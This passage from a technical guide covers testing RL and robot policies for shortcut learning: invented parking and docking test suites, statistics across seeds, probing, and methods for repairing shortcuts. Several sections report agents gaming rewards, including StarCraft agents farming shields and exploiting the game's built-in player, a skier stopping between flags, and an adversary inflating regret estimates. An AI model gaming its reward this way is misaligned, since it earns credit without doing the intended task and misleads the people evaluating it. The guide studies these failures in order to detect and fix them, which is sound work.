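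The team rejects A and runs the failure search on B. The search finds 37 crashes that the planner avoids, all of which began with the car less than 1 m from a wall. The team can prevent the car from starting the manoeuvre that close to a wall. With this limit in place, a second search of the same size finds no crashes that the planner avoids.

The team opens the held-out set only at this point, with the same limit on starting positions. B fails 14 of 600 episodes, a failure rate of 2.3 percent (95 percent interval 1.3 to 3.9 percent). In the videos, reviewers notice a rear wheel brushing the kerb in 3 of 60 episodes. The written rules cover only cars and walls, so B passes, and the team adds kerb contact to the next version of the suite.

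B is accepted for starts at least 1 m from a wall, and A is rejected. Return and video would have led to the opposite choice. Running additional ordinary test episodes would have too, because A also did slightly better on those.

### An invented suite for an indoor robot

In this second invented example, a robot has to use a camera to find its charging dock in an unfamiliar flat. It must issue "done" within 0.4 m of the dock, measured along the shortest walkable path. In the training flats, the dock was always below a window, and the simulator let the robot slide along walls.

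| Test | Change | Oracle | Episodes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | New flats from the training generator | "Done" within 0.4 m of dock | 300 | At least 270 |
| Dock away from window | Dock placed on an inside wall | Same; log stops below a window | 300 | At least 270, with at most 3 stops below a window |
| Hidden dock | Dock invisible to the camera | "Done" within 0.4 m of hidden dock | 300 | At most 15 |
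| Open plan | One inside wall removed | "Done" within 0.4 m of dock | 300 | At least 270 |
| No sliding | Collisions stop the robot | "Done" within 0.4 m of dock | 300 | Success falls at most 5 points more than the planner's |
| Relocation | Robot moved to another room after 20 steps | "Done" within 0.4 m of dock | 300 | At least 270 |
| Impossible path | None; applies to every run | Path plus remaining distance is not shorter than the shortest route | All | No violation beyond map error |
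| Failure search | Rooms, lighting and start varied | No hard collision in cases the planner solves | 2,000 | No such collision |
| Held-out set | 100 scanned flats, six episodes in each | "Done" within 0.4 m of dock | 600 | Lower 95 percent limit at least 85 percent |
| Video review | Random held-out episodes, with the robot's own view | Two reviewers | 60 | No breach of the written rules that the checks missed |

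The hidden-dock test has an upper limit because a robot that uses its camera to find the dock should rarely stop beside one it can't see. If it often does, it is probably using the window or some other feature of the room.

Success also doesn't measure how the robot moved. In Martini and colleagues' test, the four policies with perfect scores differed in their average minimum distance from obstacles, from 0.31 to 0.53 m. Five episodes are too few to rank the policies by this distance, but it is easy to log.

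For the held-out set, the number of flats matters more than the number of episodes. Six episodes in one flat share its layout and lighting, so their results tend to agree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robot hands: for a claim about unseen objects, the number that counts is the number of objects. If there are m episodes in each flat and ρ is the correlation between results in the same flat, n episodes are worth roughly this many independent ones:

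n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, 600 episodes give about as much information as 300 independent episodes if they are spread over 100 flats, but only about as much as 47 if they are spread over ten. The tester should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole flats, not single episodes.

### Why several training seeds are needed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". More episodes give a more precise estimate for one policy, but they can't be used to predict what the same training code will produce on its next run.

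Kshirsagar and Rypkema trained three policies by imitation from the same data, changing only the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The policies' success rates were 2.6, 5.1 and 11.8 percent. The 95 percent intervals for the lowest and highest rates don't overlap, so chance differences between test episodes are unlikely to explain the gap. These two policies had almost the same error on held-out training data, so measuring that error would not have revealed the difference in success rates.

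If σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between seeds, p is the average success rate, and the team tests k seeds with n episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is approximately:

√(σ² / k + p(1 − p) / (kn))

With p = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, 500 episodes on one seed give a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Spreading the same 500 episodes over five seeds reduces it to about 5 points. Extra episodes shrink only the second term, so even a million episodes on one seed would leave a standard error of 10 points. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) reports results for a robot policy over five seeds with 100 episodes each, and calculates the error from the five seed averages, not from the 500 separate episodes.

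In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied comparisons of algorithms based on only a few training runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew small samples from the results. Median scores varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons would have needed roughly 50 to 100 runs per game.

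They recommend pooling the scores from all runs and tasks and taking the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median. To get a confidence interval, they resample the runs within each task many times and recalculate the score each time. This works well with about ten runs, but with three the intervals are too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends resampling as the default, although it generally needs more data than methods that assume a particular distribution.

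The interquartile mean can hide a shortcut, although it suits comparisons of training methods. Suppose the eight parking policies park in the target space in 96, 96, 95, 95, 94, 93, 52 and 51 percent of second-gap episodes. The ordinary mean is 84 percent. The interquartile mean, which discards the two lowest and two highest scores, is 94.25 percent and does not reveal that two policies drive into the wrong space. For a shortcut test, the team should list every seed and report how many failed.

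Two failures in eight seeds give a 95 percent interval of 3 to 65 percent for the share of training runs that produce this shortcut. Even if all eight had passed, the upper bound would have been 31 percent. B's test result therefore applies only to B, and a policy retrained with the same code must go through the suite again.

### How a suite loses its value

Suppose a policy fails in 4 percent of layouts, so it fails about 12 in a suite of 300. The developers add those 12 layouts to the training set and retrain the policy until it passes them all. The policy now passes the whole suite, which would normally suggest a failure rate below 1 percent. But if it has memorised the 12 layouts, it may still fail about 12 in a new set of 300.

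High benchmark scores can depend on familiar cases. Kim describes LIBERO-PRO, a test of robot models that had scored above 90 percent on the popular LIBERO benchmark. Their success rate fell almost to zero when objects moved, the starting state changed or the instructions were reworded, and the researchers blamed memorised layouts and action sequences. In Kim's own experiment, a model that scored 97.65 percent on LIBERO passed none of 68 scenarios in ROBOGATE, a product of Kim's company. This result is harder to interpret because the other six models tested there also scored zero, which could partly reflect a mismatch between the models and the new simulator.

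The way developers report results can also inflate scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of the algorithm CURL had based its score on the highest scores, while others reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the way CURL had been scored, it did far better than CURL's published result.

A team can check for this kind of overfitting by drawing new cases from the same generator for each release and comparing the policy's pass rates on the old and new cases. If a policy passes 99 percent of 300 old cases and 96 percent of 300 new ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which suggests that tuning has affected the old score. The team should also log who has seen each set and how often. Reusable suites like those of Betten and colleagues are most useful early in development, when finding common faults quickly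 matters more than measuring the final failure rate.

New cases from the same generator can't reveal every kind of tuning. After policy A fails, the developers might add layouts with several gaps to the training set, and new policies will pass the second-gap test. But if the simulator also draws a white outline around the target space in every layout, a new policy may follow the outline and still ignore the coordinates. The old tests won't reveal this, however many new layouts the team generates, so the team needs a test that moves the outline.

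## Explaining a failed test and verifying the repair

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not what to change. Developers who immediately retrain the policy on the failed case may teach it to pass that case without removing the shortcut. They need to find out what the policy was relying on, then check that the repaired policy no longer relies on it.

### From a failure to a cause

1. Reproduce the failure with the same checkpoint, simulator version and random seed. If it doesn't recur, some source of randomness is still uncontrolled. If it does, try 20 other seeds to see whether the policy always fails this case or only sometimes.

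2. Check the oracle against the simulator's recorded state and a camera view that the checker doesn't use. Then check that the case is solvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible return in each of their mazes. Some of their test mazes were impossible, so even a perfect policy would have failed them.

3. Shrink the case. List every difference between the failed case and a similar one that the policy passes, then undo the differences one at a time. If the policy still fails, leave that difference out for good. Stop when undoing any remaining difference makes the policy pass.

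4. Write down the suspected shortcut as a rule that predicts what the policy will do, along with at least one rival explanation.

5. Design a new test in which the explanations predict different results, and record the predictions before running it.

If no planner can solve the task, a tester can compare the case with a harder version, as in the highway game described earlier. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from crashes to returns. The method uses N pairs of runs, one in each version, and reports a bug only if the easier version gives the lower return in every pair. If the policy does equally well in both versions and the runs are independent, the probability of this result by chance is at most (1/2)ᴺ, or about 0.1 percent for ten pairs.

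Suppose the parking policy from the earlier invented example passes in one layout and fails in another, and the layouts differ in the car's starting point, its heading and four of the parked cars. The tester shrinks the differences until only one remains, which is that the failing layout has an empty space between the car and its target. The tester suspects that the policy drives into the nearest gap. Another explanation is that any second gap produces unfamiliar sensor readings that the policy can't handle. To test these explanations, the tester moves the extra gap to the far side of the target. The policy should now park correctly if the first explanation is right, and still fail if the second is.

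### Probing a navigation agent's memory

Looking inside the policy can suggest a cause when several could explain its behaviour. A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the environment from the policy's internal numbers. If it succeeds, those numbers contain information about that fact, though the policy may not use it.

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) introduce a probing system called iSEE. They tested agents that had to find a named object or reach a given point in simulated rooms. Each agent's memory had 512 units, each holding a number that changed as the agent moved.

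The researchers made all the agents follow the same routes, which a person had recorded with deliberate collisions and repeat visits. At every step they saved the agent's memory values and facts from the simulator, such as whether the target was visible and which nearby places the agent could reach. They then trained decision trees to predict each fact from the memory values and tested the trees in other rooms. For the better object-finding agent, the trees could partly predict whether the space directly ahead was reachable, ranking a random reachable case above a random blocked one 75 percent of the time.

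The researchers calculated each unit's Shapley value to find which units mattered to the decision tree's prediction. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when its value is added to those of other units, over every possible order of adding them. This shows what the tree uses, not what the agent uses, so the researchers then masked the important units by fixing each at its average value and ran the agent again.

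Before masking, the agent found its object in 45.8 percent of episodes, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.23. Masking ten units linked to target visibility reduced SPL far more than masking 50 random units. Masking units linked to reachable space also lowered SPL, but the success rate rose, perhaps because the agent explored more. The agent evidently used both groups, but a tester who assumed that detecting obstacles always helps would have wrongly expected masking the second group to lower the success rate.

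Two further results show how probing can mislead:

- Among the agents that had to reach a given point, even untrained networks contained enough information to predict reachable space. Some of it came directly from the sensor that gives the target's distance and direction. A probe therefore needs an untrained network of the same design for comparison.
- Masking 50 units linked to distance from the starting point reduced one agent's success almost to zero. But six of those units also carried information about the target, and masking those six alone caused a drastic drop. The first result could easily have suggested that the agent depended on remembering its starting point.

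A tester could probe the invented robot, whose charging dock was always below a window, for "window in view" and "dock in view". If the robot follows windows, masking the units that represent "window in view" should make it stop below windows less often when the dock is elsewhere. If masking has no effect, the window may still matter, because other units may carry the same information.

### Reading and editing the rule in Pong

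A concept-bottleneck agent bases its decisions on quantities that people can name, so testers can read its rule directly. The Pong agents that revealed the opponent shortcut first list the objects on screen and their positions, then calculate relations such as distances and speeds. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose actions from these quantities, then converted it into a decision tree.

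To repair the agent, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. Random play scores −20.7 in the ordinary game.

| Policy | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using the screen image | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| Decision tree with the opponent listed | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| Decision tree without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

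The repair hardly changed the ordinary score. The result with the opponent hidden is less informative than it looks, because the repaired agent receives no information about the opponent, so hiding it does not change the agent's input. The version in which the opponent stands still is a better test because it changes how the game unfolds. Other shortcuts may remain, since object-based agents still lost performance in the HackAtari tests described earlier.

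This kind of repair requires a list of objects and relations that can describe the environment, and Delfosse and colleagues note that theirs can't yet describe a maze. Someone also has to recognise that the rule is wrong, which was possible in Pong because a person can see that the ball matters more than the opponent's paddle.

### Varying the cue during training

Most policies have no readable rule to edit, so developers usually change the training. If they know which cue the policy relies on, they can separate it from the goal in some training cases. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did this.

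When the simulator is hard to change, researchers can instead change the policy's internal description of each image, as Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) did in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*. They first deliberately created a shortcut by training an agent in 20 houses where kitchens always had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. In new layouts with the same colours, the agent found its target object 68 percent of the time, but this fell to 30 percent when they changed the wall colour of the target's room.

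Moving the expected colour to another room hurt performance even more and made episodes shorter, because the agent went to the wrong room, failed to find the object and ended the episode. When no room had the expected colour, the agent searched much more of the house. This difference supports the explanation that the agent was following wall colour and wasn't just confused by unfamiliar rooms.

The repair uses CLIP, a network that converts both images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. If I is the list for the current image, and T_red and T_green are the lists for "red wall" and "green wall", the altered description is:

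I′ = I + α(T_red − T_green)

This is meant to make a green room look red to the policy. Three colours give six such differences, and the program picked one at random at each training step, with α set to 50. Training took 90 hours of GPU time instead of 88. The method required a different version of the agent, with these success rates:

| Training | Usual wall colours | Target room's colour changed |
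|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 14% |
| With altered descriptions | 39% | 30% |

After the repair, the agent scored 16 points higher in the changed rooms but 6 points lower in the familiar ones. The test houses used the same three colours that the researchers had described to CLIP, so the results don't show how the agent would respond to yellow walls. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary colour randomisation could fix the reliance on such a simple cue where the simulator allows it.

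### Connecting separate sets of training data

For robots that learn by imitation, the cue often comes from combining several sets of demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* describes a real robot arm trained on two sets, each with its own camera viewpoint, object and instruction. The policy, π0, learned to choose its task by the viewpoint. One repair added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. A separate repair used a generative model to make images of each scene from the other viewpoint.

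| Training data | Shortcut score (0 = none) | Success with instruction and viewpoint crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added | 0 | 0.75 |
| Generated viewpoints added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The paper measures how strongly the task u and the cue v go together using normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H measures variety in bits, and I is the number of bits the cue provides about the task. For two sets of equal size that share no tasks or cues, the expression becomes 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and cues within the two sets.

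With one task and one viewpoint per set, C = 0 and Ī = 1. If each set has four equally common viewpoints of its own, C = 4 and Ī falls to 0.5, but I is still 1 bit because the task can be identified perfectly from any viewpoint. I itself falls when the sets have something in common. If the third object makes up half of each set, I falls to 0.5 bits and Ī to 0.4.

More variety can therefore fail to help or even do harm. In a simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success in the crossed cases dropped to zero. Developers need to vary the cue independently of the task.

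### Retraining on failures found by testing

Developers can also retrain a policy without knowing the cue, by starting some training episodes from states where the policy failed. Eniser and colleagues tested this in six environments, including a Moon landing and simplified driving. They generated pairs of easier and harder states before training, then tested the policy on them after every 2 percent of training. They collected the states that exposed a bug and added those that did so repeatedly more than once, so that training was more likely to start from them.

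The chance of starting an episode from this collection was:

p = a(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the average change in return from one episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest return, and a is usually 0.5. If Δ is 0.2, 40 percent of episodes start from known bugs. When training becomes unstable, p falls and more episodes begin from ordinary starts.

Compared with standard training at similar returns, the method clearly reduced the number of bugs in two environments, slightly reduced it in two more, and had mixed results in the other two. The method also produced high-return policies a little less often. Eniser and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit when it has few bugs to train on, and that in hard tasks it may lose the ability to start normally.

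The bug count used the same pool of states that supplied the extra training starts, so part of the improvement could be memorisation. Counting bugs in a new pool would have revealed this.

### Training on levels with high regret

Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy earns there:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level and V is the expected return. A mouse that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Training on the levels with the highest regret therefore selects mazes that expose the shortcut, even if nobody has identified it.

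Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has a return in deployment within ε of the best possible. This holds if the deployment levels belong to the set considered in training.

Their program kept a store of high-regret levels, trained the policy on them and regularly checked new levels to see if they belonged there. One version also made small edits to stored levels. Where the cheese was usually in one corner of the maze, standard training needed it to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of mazes, while every regret-based version worked with 1 percent. With exact regret values from the graph algorithm, the version that edited levels worked in all three of their environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the cue.

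Most tasks have no such algorithm, so the program must estimate the best possible return, for example by using the highest return the policy has earned in that level. If the policy has never succeeded there, the estimated regret can be zero, and the program skips the level where the policy most needs training. This probably explains why the editing version did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests when it used estimates. The method also needs a generator or editor that can produce levels separating the goal from the cue, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

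Regret estimates can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, an earlier method that estimates regret by comparing two agents. A third program sets the agents' challenges and is rewarded for widening the gap between them. In a robot-control task, this program seemed to tell the agents apart. It pushed one much harder and made the task easier for the other, so estimated regret rose but training failed.

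### When a repair leads to another exploit

Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents whose reward led them to farm regenerating shields. After the developers fixed the reward, the agents broke the simulator by leaving the area they controlled and letting the game's built-in player fight for them.

The order of events is uncertain, because Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, recalls seeing this behaviour in the first experiments, without the extra rewards for damage. Either way, correcting the shield reward could not have closed the other loophole. The new policy would probably also have passed a test that counted repeated shield damage, because the built-in player fought normally.

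In Delfosse and colleagues' skiing experiment, the player must ski between pairs of flags, but the game gives the reward for this only at the end. The researchers added a reward for staying close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. That agent would have passed a test that measured only distance from the flags. The researchers then added a reward for speed. With both added rewards, the average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the original agent and −4,336 for people.

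### Confirmed, partial or moved elsewhere

Once developers have used a failed case to design a repair, the policy passing that case is weak evidence that the repair works. Fresh tests should include new layouts, new values of the old cue, such as yellow walls, and other cues that the repair may have introduced. The team should set the pass marks before retraining and rerun the whole test suite and the failure search afterwards.

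A repair is confirmed if the policy meets those marks on fresh cases, follows the old cue no more often than chance, and still passes the other tests. It is partial if the policy follows the cue less often but still too often, or if it performs worse on the ordinary task. The repair has replaced one shortcut with another if the policy no longer follows the old cue but earns its reward in another unintended way. The wall-colour repair is partial by these criteria, because success still fell by 9 points when the colour changed.

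In this invented example, the team retrains parking policy A in four ways. The new training layouts have several gaps, but in some versions the target is always slightly wider than the others. The first column counts passes in the 141 layouts where A originally chose the wrong space. Each of the other tests has 300 new episodes. To pass, a policy must succeed in at least 285 and stop in the other gap no more than 3 times.

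| Policy | Old failures passed | Second gap: target | Second gap: other gap | Other gap made wider: target | Ordinary parking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 141 | 171 | 122 | 166 | 293 | Memorised the old cases |
| A2 | 133 | 268 | 27 | 262 | 291 | Partial |
| A3 | 140 | 291 | 2 | 34 | 292 | Moved elsewhere |
| A4 | 139 | 290 | 2 | 289 | 290 | Confirmed |

A1 does best on the old failures but worst on new layouts with a second gap. A3 passes the test that originally exposed the fault, but now chooses the widest gap. Only A4 passes every test. It still fails two of the old cases, but that is fewer than the four or five expected from its failure rate of about 3 percent in ordinary parking.

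The confirmation applies only to A4 and the cues tested, not to other policies trained in the same way. Both gap tests should stay in the suite because later training could bring either shortcut back.
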